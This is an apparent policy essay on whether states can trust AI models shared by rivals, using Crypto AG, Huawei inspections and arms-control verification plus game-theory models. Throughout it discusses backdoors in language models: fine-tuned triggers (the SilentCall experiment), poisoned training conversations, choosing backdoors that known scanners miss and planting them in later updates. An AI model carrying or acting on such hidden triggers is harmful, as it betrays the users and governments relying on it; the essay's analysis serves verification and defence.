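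The Chinese government rejects the bans. In February 2025 its foreign ministry said that China had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and never would. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reported that, after the Homeland Security order, ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said Beijing opposed stretching the idea of national security and politicizing trade and technology. The first reply does not address the main concern, which is that Chinese law lets the state obtain the data legally. The second is stronger against the order's treatment of weights, for which the department offered little evidence. China's regulator had offered no more evidence when it questioned Nvidia about the H20.

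American critics object instead that fear of open models hurts the United States. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that rules penalising them would leave leadership in open models to other countries. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* compares open models to the software behind the web, which became more reliable because its developers published the code and let others find the faults.

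The comparison works for the programs that come with a model but less well for its weights, which volunteers cannot check line by line. Outsiders can still use open weights to run experiments like CrowdStrike's, whose results would have been much harder to interpret if the tests had been run through DeepSeek's website. Users can also run the model with no connection to its maker, but they lose that advantage under bans that treat downloaded weights and foreign chatbots alike.

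### Why American companies use the models anyway

Many American companies have looked at the same risks and adopted the models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash told the committees that it had authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, so officials could not have learned of the use from invoices or contracts.

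Price and quality explain most of the demand for Chinese models. Airbnb had publicly called Qwen "fast and cheap", a phrase that Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar quoted back to the company (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). Even in a letter questioning DoorDash's judgement, they accepted that Chinese models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). The three most-used models on OpenRouter in October 2026 were all Chinese (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*).

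These companies also face a smaller danger than a ministry would. They run the models on American servers, which removes most of the worry about data. A backdoor in a booking assistant could embarrass Airbnb or expose some customers, but it could not disrupt an army. Heavy use also helps test the model. Airbnb's assistant handles 80,000 exchanges a day, or about 29 million a year. If staff or customers would notice any misbehaviour, a year without it would suggest that a trigger appears in fewer than one exchange in ten million. That would be reassuring for holiday bookings, but a power company could not infer from it how Qwen would behave during a blackout.

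Programming tools are riskier, because the code they write ends up in other companies' products. A subtle flaw might go unnoticed for years, and the company that chose the cheap model would suffer only part of the damage. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies will always neglect security to get lower initial costs. DoorDash's evidence suggests that switching models would usually be easy. It said it could move most uses almost at once, but that replacing a model embedded in a larger system might take up to six months.

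The large number of adapted versions adds a risk that has little to do with Beijing. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). Any of them could have planted a backdoor by fine-tuning, as Pallakonda and colleagues did with Qwen models in their SilentCall experiment. A company that found such a backdoor might blame Alibaba, Qwen's developer, for something another developer had added.

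Officials seem to have accepted that they cannot simply forbid all use of Chinese models. In November 2026 Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering a rule that would make companies disclose when they use them. This would discourage their use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The two House chairmen asked the president to give American developers of open models access to federal computing power and to have agencies use their products.

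### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government has also declared an American AI developer, Anthropic, a supply chain risk. In February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* reports that the government gave itself six months to phase it out. The order followed months of argument over military use of Anthropic's model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

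The dispute began over contract terms, but the government later argued in court that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation if it disapproved. Anthropic answered that it had no backdoor or kill switch in the military's systems and that its staff could not log in to alter the model there. The government based its case on what a supplier with strong views might do in a future version, and did not show that a hidden function existed.

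Anthropic sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under another section of the 2018 law that Homeland Security later used against DeepSeek. Both rulings were provisional, and neither decided whether Anthropic was a risk.

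The Pentagon had remedies against Anthropic that it would not have against a Chinese supplier. It could question the company's executives under oath, write guarantees into a contract and ask an American court to enforce them. But American researchers can examine DeepSeek's models more closely than they can examine Claude, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights.

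## Earlier cases of states using equipment from a rival

Nobody has publicly shown a planted backdoor in a major AI model, but governments have planted them in other products. In the best-documented case, a Swiss company sold rigged cipher machines, which turn messages into code, to much of the world. Pakistan and Britain later had reasons to distrust foreign equipment, and arms-control engineers have spent decades designing devices that two hostile states could both rely on.

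### Crypto AG's rigged cipher machines

Daily Sabah (2020) reports that Crypto AG sold coding devices to some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. Many of them trusted the company because Switzerland was neutral. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, which draws on leaked CIA and German documents, reports that the founder, Boris Hagelin, had cooperated informally with American codebreakers since the early 1950s. In June 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company for 25 million Swiss francs, then about $7 million, and took half each. The agencies hid the purchase behind a Liechtenstein law firm that did not know who the owners were. The German company Siemens was ready to pose as the owner if anyone asked.

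An electronic cipher machine uses a secret key to generate a stream of bits (ones and zeros), which it combines with the message. The receiver's machine generates the same stream from the same key and removes it to recover the message. The message is safe only if nobody without the key can work out the stream. Crypto AG's machines generated theirs with shift registers, rows of bits that move one place at each step. The bit at one end drops out and becomes part of the stream, and the machine fills the gap at the other end by adding bits from certain positions. The NSA, the American codebreaking agency, designed arrangements of these registers whose output looked random to customers but which its own computers could break.

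The backdoor in the machines was a weaker code. Only one of them, a device for encrypting speech, is known to have transmitted its keys. At first, NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland could buy secure versions, but the NSA gradually stopped allowing allies such as Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey to buy them.

By 1977 the NSA was reading about 57% of the coded messages it intercepted. Without Crypto AG, it would have read an estimated 29% at most. In 1988 it decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, or 80 to 90% of Iran's total. The agencies had reason to present their operation as a success, so these figures may overstate how much it achieved.

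### Why customers who found the weakness kept buying

Among the company's customers, Italy and Egypt had found the weakness in one machine by 1976, and the Argentine navy found another weakness in 1979. Earlier in 1979, one of its engineers, Jürg Spörndli, who did not know about the CIA's role, had worked out how to break the company's best-selling series using only 100 characters of a message in both plain and coded form.

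Each time, Crypto AG supplied an improved code that the NSA could still break with more computing power. After the 1982 Falklands War, Argentina learned that foreign intelligence services had read its messages, and it summoned the company's mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, whom the agencies had recruited. Widman blamed an old-fashioned voice scrambler and insisted that the digital machines were secure, and Argentina kept buying them. When Egypt finally changed supplier, it chose an Austrian company that was also under Western control, although the extent of that control is unclear.

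These customers were right that their machines were weak, but a planted weakness looks like a design mistake, and they let the company that had planted it do the repairs.

In the early 1980s, the Swiss government could not determine whether Crypto AG's machines had been tampered with, even with one to examine and a good idea of what to look for. According to GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of a Swiss parliamentary inquiry, the company's former head of research told the Swiss federal police in 1977 that German and American intelligence owned the company and were weakening its exports. In 1982, Swiss army communications specialists obtained a suspect machine from a neighbouring country. Its circuit did not match the description in the user's manual, but the specialists concluded the following year that they could neither prove tampering nor finally rule it out.

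The secret began to come out after Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, in March 1992. He was released nine months later on bail of $1 million and told the press that the machines were rigged. The Swiss police questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company, but only two could describe any tampering, and the police never established who owned it. Swiss foreign intelligence had known who the owners were since autumn 1993 but told the police that it had no evidence of foreign control. The BND sold its share to the CIA, and the company stayed in business until 2018. Journalists published the full story in February 2020, almost 50 years after the purchase.

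Every check confirmed that Crypto AG had never sold the Swiss authorities a weak device. This is weak evidence that the checks were good, since Hagelin had insisted that Switzerland receive secure equipment. Better evidence is that Swiss specialists found weaknesses in several types of device and corrected them without the supplier. Another Swiss company had sold insecure machines to the federal administration, including its intelligence services.

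The GPDel concluded that a state can judge a cipher machine only if it has the skills to break one. It also wanted suppliers to be Swiss-owned and to develop and build their machines in Switzerland, where the government could influence the design. Crypto AG had shown that a supplier could not be trusted just because it was Swiss.

### Nuclear weapon locks for Pakistan

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might get hold of a Pakistani nuclear weapon. They considered sharing advanced technology with Pakistan to prevent unauthorised use of its weapons. The United States had given the Soviet Union basic designs for such technology four decades earlier. According to AFP, citing a 2007 New York Times investigation, the Bush administration decided that the law did not allow it to share the technology with Pakistan. The Pakistanis also suspected that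 any American-made technology in their warheads might contain a secret kill switch.

According to the New York Times, the United States instead spent almost $100 million on helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detection equipment, training for Pakistani staff and a training centre in Pakistan. The aid could help guard the weapons without putting an American part inside them. Guards could replace goggles that failed, but a hidden switch in the warheads could leave Pakistan without a deterrent when it needed one.

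The United States never handed over the locks, so nobody could examine them, and the public record does not show whether it would have hidden anything in them. Pakistan had grounds for concern. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) describes a Pakistani fear that the United States or India would attack the arsenal pre-emptively, and an attacker would benefit from disabling the weapons first. It would also have been hard to reassure Pakistan about the locks, because a weapon lock is meant to stop the weapon from working, and the circuits for a hidden kill switch would have much in common with it.

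### Huawei's evaluation centre in Banbury

Britain's telephone and internet operators bought a lot of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and in 2010 the government and the company agreed on arrangements for inspecting it. A centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examined the products and their source code, the readable text that programmers write. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021) notes that the centre belonged to a company Huawei indirectly owned. The board, led by British cybersecurity officials, supervised the work and advised the government's National Security Adviser.

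In its 2016 Annual Report, the board concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". By its 2018 report, the board could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage those risks in the long term.

One reason was that the centre could not easily show that the source code it had read matched the code running in British networks. Network equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. If the supplier gives inspectors clean source code but makes the installed binary from a different version, the inspectors learn nothing about the product by reading the source.

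To check that they have read the right code, inspectors can compile the source again and see whether the result matches the installed binary bit for bit. But compilers often write incidental details into the binary, such as the date or the names of folders on the programmer's computer, and different versions of a compiler produce different instructions. Two binaries made from the same source may therefore differ in thousands of places even if nobody has tampered with them, and any of these differences could hide a real change. A supplier can avoid this by controlling the whole process so that the same source always produces the same file, which engineers call a repeatable build. Capacity Media reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted repeatable builds for every Huawei product in the country. The centre also found that Huawei had too little control over the security-critical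 software from other companies in its products.

In 2019 the board found further significant problems in Huawei's engineering but did not blame them on interference by the Chinese state, according to Li and Soo of the South China Morning Post. Converge Digest reports that in 2020 the board described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use. Total Telecom reported that in 2021 the board acknowledged considerable progress in some areas but saw no overall improvement in software quality over three years.

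In these reports, the inspectors described careless engineering but no planted backdoor. This is some evidence in Huawei's favour, since the inspectors had far more access than an ordinary customer. However, careless engineering makes a backdoor easier to hide, because one more flaw among many would not stand out, and Huawei could plausibly call it a mistake.

Britain excluded Huawei from its 5G mobile networks for a different reason. In May 2020 the United States tightened sanctions that cut the company off from chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for products built with whatever parts Huawei found instead. In July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The centre stayed open to examine the equipment still in use.

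### One measuring device that both sides must trust

When two states agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, the inspecting state wants proof that the object in a sealed container is a warhead. A radiation detector could provide it, but the full measurement would reveal secrets of the design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a system around the detector that releases only an agreed answer, such as a green light if the container holds more than a certain amount of plutonium.

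Each side then has reason to suspect the other of tampering with the device. The host, whose warhead it is, could rig it to show green for a fake, and the inspectors could rig it to record the secret measurements. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, point out that both sides will therefore want to be the last to examine it in private. The three physicists, from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, propose a procedure that avoids this conflict:

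1. The two sides design the device together.
2. The host checks several identical copies to make sure they will not leak secrets.
3. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home.
4. They test the copy they took home however they like, including by taking it apart.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy together at the host's site.
6. They use it to measure the warhead.

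The host has examined every copy, so it knows the one in use is safe. The inspectors never get to open that copy, but the host cannot predict which one they will choose.

Suppose there are ten copies, the inspectors take one home, and their examination always reveals tampering. If the host rigs all ten, the inspectors will certainly find out. If it rigs only one, there is a one in ten chance that they will use it. The host does best by rigging five. The chance that the inspectors use a rigged copy and take home a clean one is then

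5/10 × 5/9 ≈ 28%,

but there is a 50% chance that they take home a rigged one and expose the fraud. If they take three copies home, the host's best chance of success falls to about 13%, and it would more likely than not be caught. A state that valued the treaty would hardly take that risk.

Both sides also need a device they can fully understand. MacArthur and colleagues recommend a simple, modular design with no unnecessary functions and documentation detailed enough for an outsider to build a copy. The device should store nothing secret when it is switched off. Neither side may add a part that the other does not understand.

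Britain and Norway tried designing equipment together. Because Norway has no nuclear weapons, British engineers could not show their Norwegian colleagues real warhead measurements. According to a UK government account, the team used radioactive cobalt-60 as a substitute so that everyone could discuss the design freely. In a 2009 exercise, the two countries swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed state and British inspectors monitoring the dismantling of its imaginary weapon.

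Philippe and Glaser (2014) propose doing without the information barrier. Detectors with no electronics compare the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The host secretly presets each detector so that a real warhead would bring them all to the same total. If a real warhead would add 300 counts to a detector, for example, the host starts it at 700 so that it ends on 1,000. The identical totals reveal nothing about the warhead's design, while a fake leaves an uneven pattern. The inspectors choose at random which set of detectors to use on which object, so the host cannot safely prepare one set to suit a fake.

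MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge practical problems with their procedure. Inspectors have to guard the chosen copies inside the host's facility, which can be cumbersome and expensive. Realistic tests need several kilograms of nuclear material that the host controls. The procedure also assumes that both states want the agreement to work. They usually have some reason to, because the state that hosts one inspection will often carry out the next.

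### Which checks work for AI models

Random selection catches a cheat who has to tamper with physical objects one at a time. It does not work on a finished AI model, because copies of a file are identical and a backdoor is in all of them or in none. Identical copies do solve one of the problems in Banbury, since a recipient can easily confirm that the weights it is running are, bit for bit, the weights it tested.

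The recipient cannot trace the model's weights back to anything readable. Even if the giver shared its training data and code, and the recipient could afford to repeat the training, small differences in how the chips round and add numbers could produce different weights. An exact match would show only that the giver had shared the real data and code, and the data could still contain hidden poisoned examples.

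The arms-control engineers' demand for simplicity is just as hard to meet. They could insist on a device that does one thing because they needed only one answer. A frontier model is valuable because it can do many things, and by their standard all of it is a black box. Joint design might carry over better to AI if the two states trained a model together.

The weakness in Crypto AG's machines affected every message, so a good mathematician could find it in ordinary use. A model's recipient would not have this advantage, because a backdoor can be made to act only on inputs that contain a trigger. A recipient that did notice something strange would then face Argentina's problem, since any correction from the giver would be another file that it could not read. The Swiss avoided this by making their own repairs, but a state would need experts nearly as good as the giver's to do that with a frontier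 model.

Pakistan's solution is the easiest to apply to AI models because it does not depend on inspection. Pakistan accepted foreign equipment for guarding its weapons but not for the weapons themselves. A government could likewise use a rival's model for routine work but not for military command. It would then go without the model where it might help most, as Pakistan went without American locks.

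## How the fear of backdoors changes what sharing a model signals

A state might give a rival its best model partly to show that it does not want to dominate. A promise would do little to convince the rival, because a state that did want to dominate would make the same promise. Giving up a valuable lead is more persuasive, because it should hurt a hostile state more than a friendly one. The possibility of a backdoor makes the gift less persuasive even if nobody has planted one, because a hostile state may be giving up less than it seems to.

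### Why a costly gift can show good intent

The theory of costly signals comes from economics. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagines an employer who cannot tell good workers from weak ones when hiring. A weak worker is worth 1 to the employer and a good worker 2. Education makes nobody more productive in this example, but each unit costs a weak worker 1 and a good worker only 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units raises a worker's pay by 1, and it would cost a weak worker 1.5 but a good worker only 0.75. Only good workers get that much education, so the employer is right to pay more to those who have it.

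The signal works because education is harder for one group to get than for the other. If it were equally hard for both, either both would study or neither would, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, applied costly signals to mistrust between states. Trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain why they might be more willing. Both kinds of state suffer if a rival exploits their cooperation, but cooperating also means giving up the chance to exploit the rival, which only a hostile state wants. Cutting an army, for example, is a greater loss for a state that planned to use it for conquest.

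Sharing a frontier model could work the same way. Friendly and hostile givers would both lose sales and some security, but a hostile giver would also lose the lead it meant to use against the recipient.

### How a backdoor refunds a hostile giver

A small example shows what a backdoor changes. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose either kind of giver gains 6 from being trusted, but a friendly giver loses 4 by sharing the model and a hostile one loses 10. Sharing would leave the friendly giver 6 − 4 = 2 better off and the hostile giver 4 worse off, so only the friendly giver shares, and the recipient can infer good intent from the gift.

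Now suppose that the hostile giver can plant a working backdoor worth 7 to it. Its payoff from sharing becomes

6 − 10 + 7 = 3.

Both kinds of giver now share, so the recipient learns nothing from the gift about whether the giver is friendly or hostile. The hostile giver gains more than the friendly one because the backdoor has reduced its net cost to 3. In Spence's model, this would be like refunding weak workers most of their fees after they graduate.

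A friendly giver cannot solve this by making a bigger sacrifice. If the recipient also asked for a data centre that would cost either giver 2.5, only the hostile giver would accept, because it would still gain 0.5 while the friendly one would lose 0.5.

A backdoor has this effect here only if it is worth more than 4. One that fools a single image classifier might be worth less, but one that could disrupt an army's planning during a war might be worth far more.

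*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) describes "reducible costs", which a state pays in advance and can partly recover by doing what it said it would. A government that threatens war and builds bomb shelters recovers some of the expense if it fights, because the shelters reduce its losses. Quek compared four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults, and only reducible costs made a threat more credible even when the cost was low. A backdoor in a shared model has the opposite effect, because the giver recovers the cost of sharing by betraying the recipient.

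Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are pessimistic about costly signals from a state that is close to a decisive lead in AI. An aggressive state has even more reason than a restrained one to prevent a rival from attacking early, so it would be willing to spend money to look harmless. Sharing a model ought to be more convincing because it gives the rival some of the power that comes from AI, but a backdoor would let the giver take some of that power back.

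### Why imperfect inspection can deter

Suppose the recipient inspects the model and finds a backdoor with probability *p*. If it finds one, the giver loses the recipient's trust and the use of the backdoor, plus a further 5 from sanctions or a damaged reputation. A false alarm does the same damage to a friendly giver's standing.

| What happens | Friendly giver's payoff | Hostile giver's payoff |
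|---|---|---|
| It keeps the model | 0 | 0 |
| It shares a clean model and the recipient trusts it | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| It shares a clean model and there is a false alarm | −4 − 5 = −9 | −10 − 5 = −15 |
| It shares a model with a backdoor that the recipient misses | Does not arise | 6 − 10 + 7 = 3 |
| It shares a model with a backdoor that the recipient discovers | Does not arise | −10 − 5 = −15 |

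On average, a hostile giver that plants a backdoor can expect

3 × (1 − *p*) − 15 × *p* = 3 − 18*p*.

This falls below zero once *p* exceeds 3/18, or one in six. An inspection that missed four backdoors out of five would therefore still deter the hostile giver, who would be risking a loss of 15 for a gain of 3. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives a general rule for arms control that gives the same threshold for these numbers.

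If the giver had not known about the inspection when it offered the model, a clean result from an inspection this weak would hardly change the recipient's estimate. But a giver that knows in advance has to decide whether to risk being caught. With the payoffs in the example, a hostile giver would not offer the model at all, so the recipient learns more from the offer than from the scan.

The threshold rises with the value of the backdoor. If the backdoor were worth 20 instead of 7, the hostile giver would gain 16 when the backdoor worked, and the recipient would need more than a 52% chance of finding it.

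False alarms limit how strict the recipient can be. If it wrongly flags clean models at a rate *f*, a friendly giver can expect

2 × (1 − *f*) − 9 × *f* = 2 − 11*f*,

so sharing stops paying once *f* exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, points out that an inspector who always accuses never misses a violation, but the treaty collapses. Heavier penalties have a similar drawback. If the further penalty were 14 instead of 5, a one in nine chance of discovery would deter the hostile giver, but false alarms would have to stay below 10% for the friendly one to take part. Accidental flaws in honest models would add to the false alarms.

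Successful deterrence also makes alarms harder to interpret. Suppose a scanner catches 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If the recipient thinks 20% of givers would plant a backdoor, a positive result means an 81% chance that the model has one. If the scanner has deterred most hostile givers and only 2% of givers would still try, the same result means a 26% chance. O'Neill shows that a better verification system can therefore leave an inspector less sure how to interpret suspicious evidence.

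A recipient in that position might be tempted to ignore alarms or stop inspecting. Avenhaus finds that full compliance is not stable if inspections can produce false alarms and the inspector can skip them. Once everyone complies, every alarm is false, so the inspector stops inspecting and cheating becomes worthwhile again. Compliance can be stable if the inspector credibly commits to inspecting at a chosen false alarm rate. For a shared model, the recipient would have to state beforehand what evidence it would count as finding a backdoor and how it would respond.

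### When the giver knows what the inspector will miss

The giver acts on its own estimate of *p*, which may differ greatly from a scanner's published score. Microsoft's scanner caught far more than one in six of the backdoors in its main test, but a hostile giver can choose one that the known scanners miss. If the giver is certain that the recipient cannot find it, *p* is zero and the giver's payoff is 3 again. A heavier penalty makes no difference, because the giver does not expect to be caught.

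Designing the inspection together could even help a rival that shares a model in bad faith. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a state could use joint work on verification tools to insert hidden flaws that would let it fake compliance later.

The recipient can restore some deterrence by keeping a detection method secret. Suppose the giver's backdoor passes every public scanner, but the giver thinks there is a one in four chance that the recipient has a private method that would catch it 80% of the time. The giver then estimates *p* at 20%, and the backdoor is no longer worth planting. This works only if the giver is unsure of the recipient's abilities. A state far ahead in AI may have little doubt that it can fool a state far behind, and recipients that are far behind need reassurance most.

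Cryptographers have not proved that an ordinary language model can contain an undetectable backdoor, but suspicion alone can stop sharing from signaling friendliness. A friendly giver cannot show that it does not know how to hide a backdoor. If suspicion reduces the value of the recipient's trust from 6 to 3 for the giver, and the giver loses 4 by sharing, it is better off keeping its model. The recipient may then take a friendly giver's decision not to share as a sign of hostility.

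### Suspicion as a pretext

A recipient may also have reasons to claim that it suspects a backdoor when it does not. It might want to protect its own AI companies, gain an advantage in trade talks or avoid owing a rival a favour. Some observers read China's complaint about Nvidia's H20 chip this way. The giver can never fully refute such a claim, because nobody can prove that a large model has no backdoor.

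O'Neill describes a similar problem in the arms control debates of the 1980s. Reagan administration officials wanted verification that would leave as little ambiguity as possible about Soviet compliance. The technology of the time could not provide certainty for any agreement under discussion, and O'Neill warned that opponents of arms control could use the demand as a slogan to block worthwhile treaties. A government could likewise sound prudent by insisting on proof that a rival's model had no backdoor, knowing that such proof was impossible.

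Outsiders can't easily tell a pretext from honest distrust. In O'Neill's analysis, a government's decision to accuse depends on the evidence, how likely it already thought cheating was, and what it would gain or lose in each case. So two governments can look at the same scan and reasonably disagree. A government that sees little benefit in the agreement will also accuse on weaker evidence, without being dishonest.

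The logic of costly signals applies to accusations too. An accusation is more believable if a government with no real suspicion would lose a lot by making it. It is therefore fairly convincing when the government refuses a model its country badly needs, but not when the model competes with a favoured domestic product.

A political accusation harms a friendly giver as much as a technical error does. Suppose a scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean models, and there is a separate 15% chance that the recipient accuses the giver for political reasons. The chance of at least one false accusation is then about 19%, just over the limit at which a friendly giver stops sharing. A recipient that uses suspicion as a bargaining tool may therefore discourage the givers it most wants to hear from.

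### A gift that stays in isolation

A careful recipient might run the model only on isolated machines and keep it away from the army and the power grid. These precautions make a backdoor less useful, which should discourage a hostile giver. But they also mean the giver gives up less by sharing the model, since its rival cannot use it where it would matter most.

Suppose isolation reduces the backdoor's value from 7 to 2, and the amount the hostile giver loses by sharing from 10 to 5. If the recipient still responded with trust worth 6, the hostile giver would gain 6 − 5 + 2 = 3, as before. The recipient would be safer but would know no more about the giver's intentions.

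Yoder and Haynes tested how the stakes affect trust in a laboratory game with 321 people, nearly all of them students. Players in pairs chose twice whether to cooperate. "Benign" players earned most if both cooperated, and "hostile" players earned most by exploiting a partner who cooperated. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves, because many hostile players cooperated at first to win their partner's trust. When the first round was worth twice as much as the second, benign players made nearly 85% of the cooperative first moves, but they cooperated less often in that round.

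Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first round's stakes were intermediate. In Kydd's theory, two friendly states can always find suitable stakes, however little they trust each other at first. In the experiment, though, when each player had only a one in three chance of being benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for small sums are a rough guide to how governments behave, but the result suggests that two friendly states with a long history of suspicion might find it hard to start cooperating.

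A recipient could start with important but not vital uses, such as tax administration, and then extend them. A failure there would not leave the recipient country defenceless, and the giver would still be giving up more than if the model stayed in a laboratory.

### Why a clean model says little about the next one

A hostile giver could also share a clean model first and plant a backdoor in a later version. In the example, sharing a clean model leaves the hostile giver 4 worse off overall. If it can then send an update without further loss, an undiscovered backdoor worth more than 4 would outweigh the initial loss. A clean first model may therefore be part of the deception, like the hostile players' cooperative first moves in the laboratory game.

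Even a giver that was sincere at first may change its intentions. Patell and Guest note that most theories of costly signals assume that a state's intentions stay the same, even though governments and the people in them change. A fine or a loss of trade that would deter a state today also might not deter one that expected its growing lead in AI to make it many times richer. Patell and Guest add that a guarantee about one AI system does not automatically cover the systems it helps to build. A recipient would at least control that step if it used a clean model to develop the successor itself instead of waiting for the giver's next release.

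The recipient can refuse updates, and it can rule out a secret replacement through the periodic checks of the weights that *AI Integrity* (2026) describes. But a model that never changes soon falls behind, so the recipient would lose much of the gift's benefit. If it wants the newer version, it has to inspect the new weights and ask again whether a hostile giver would have sent them.

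## Arrangements that could make a shared model trustworthy

If a recipient cannot confirm that a model is safe by inspecting it, it can still limit what the model can damage. It can also ask outsiders to examine the model and ask the giver to show how it made the model. The table lists the main arrangements, starting with those that require the least from the giver.

| Arrangement | What the giver reveals | What the recipient can check | Main cost | Backdoors that remain possible |
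|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited use | The weights | The model's outputs and actions | The model does no critical work | Any, though they can act only through the permitted tasks |
| Methods instead of weights | Research, tests and safety rules | Nearly everything it receives | The recipient must build its own model | Those hidden in shared data or tools |
| Neutral audit | Weights to the recipient, and training data and code to the auditors | That its file is the one the auditors examined | Leaks, and auditors who may be corrupt | Those that every honest auditor misses |
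| Disclosure of the training | Data, code and training records | That this training produced these weights | The giver's methods, and part of the training bill again | Those in the data, and some small changes to the weights |
| Joint training | Nearly everything, as the work proceeds | Each step, including the source of the random numbers | The leading state's advantage | Those in data that both sides accepted, or in the equipment |

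### Using the model where a failure would do little harm

Security engineers normally give a program only the permissions its job requires and keep it off networks it doesn't need. For a rival's model, that would mean running it on an isolated machine, letting it read only selected documents, and preventing it from sending messages, installing software or changing records. Staff would log what the model does and transfer its results off the machine themselves.

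A shared model is best suited to tasks where a mistake does little harm and staff can easily spot it. Summarizing foreign newspapers would qualify, because a clerk can check the summary against the original article. Writing software is a poor choice, because the code runs outside the model's isolated machine with its own permissions. The recipient's engineers could review the code as they would an unknown contractor's work, but they might still miss a subtle flaw.

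The recipient can also keep some triggers away from the model. Few tasks require the ministry's name, the server's name or today's date, and a simple program can replace them with neutral labels. This doesn't work when the trigger is the subject of the task, such as troop movements in a report the model has to summarise.

An office that starts by using a shared model to summarise newspapers may later let go of the people who used to write the summaries, making even this low-stakes model hard to switch off. The recipient therefore needs a substitute, perhaps an older model of its own, and should practise switching to it.

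Even with these precautions, a model with a backdoor could still slant its summaries on one topic.

### Sharing methods instead of weights

The giver could instead share knowledge that the recipient's engineers can read, such as safety research or ways of testing models. Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of safety work in which rivals might cooperate. For each, they asked whether cooperation could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets, or give a participant a chance to do harm. They concluded that working together on verification research and shared protocols suited rivals better than working together on infrastructure or model evaluations.

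Verification here means confirming a claim about an AI system. An inspector learns less by confirming that a developer used a stated dataset than by trying to discover what the dataset was, so the two sides can agree in advance how much to reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets states fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. The planes carry only sensors of an agreed resolution, and the observed country can inspect the plane before the flight or provide its own aircraft.

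To stop a rival from hiding flaws in jointly built verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Shared protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so they reveal little. The two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on standards for protecting model weights from theft. States sometimes steer international standards to favour their own companies, but that is more a commercial problem than a security one.

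Evaluations are more delicate because testers try to get the best performance out of a model to find out how dangerous it could be, and the same techniques can make a rival's model more useful. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" improved language models' results on many tasks, and developers later built it into some reasoning models. Joint testing can also require access to the other side's models and computers, which either side could use to tamper with them, so sharing a list of test questions is much safer.

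A recipient that gets methods instead of weights trains its own model, so the giver can't hide anything directly in the weights. The giver could still hide poisoned conversations in a shared dataset, such as a collection of examples for safety training. About a thousand such conversations made the SilentCall backdoor reliable. But the recipient could read the shared examples or leave them out.

This kind of exchange already has a base. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other pair of countries, and that since 2017 Chinese co-authors have been the most common foreign partners on American AI safety papers. But shared methods do little for a state that is falling behind, because it would still need the chips, data and skill to train a frontier model. This option therefore doesn't provide the balance of power that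 Goldstein and Salib wanted rivals to achieve by sharing.

### Audits by a neutral body, or by several that distrust one another

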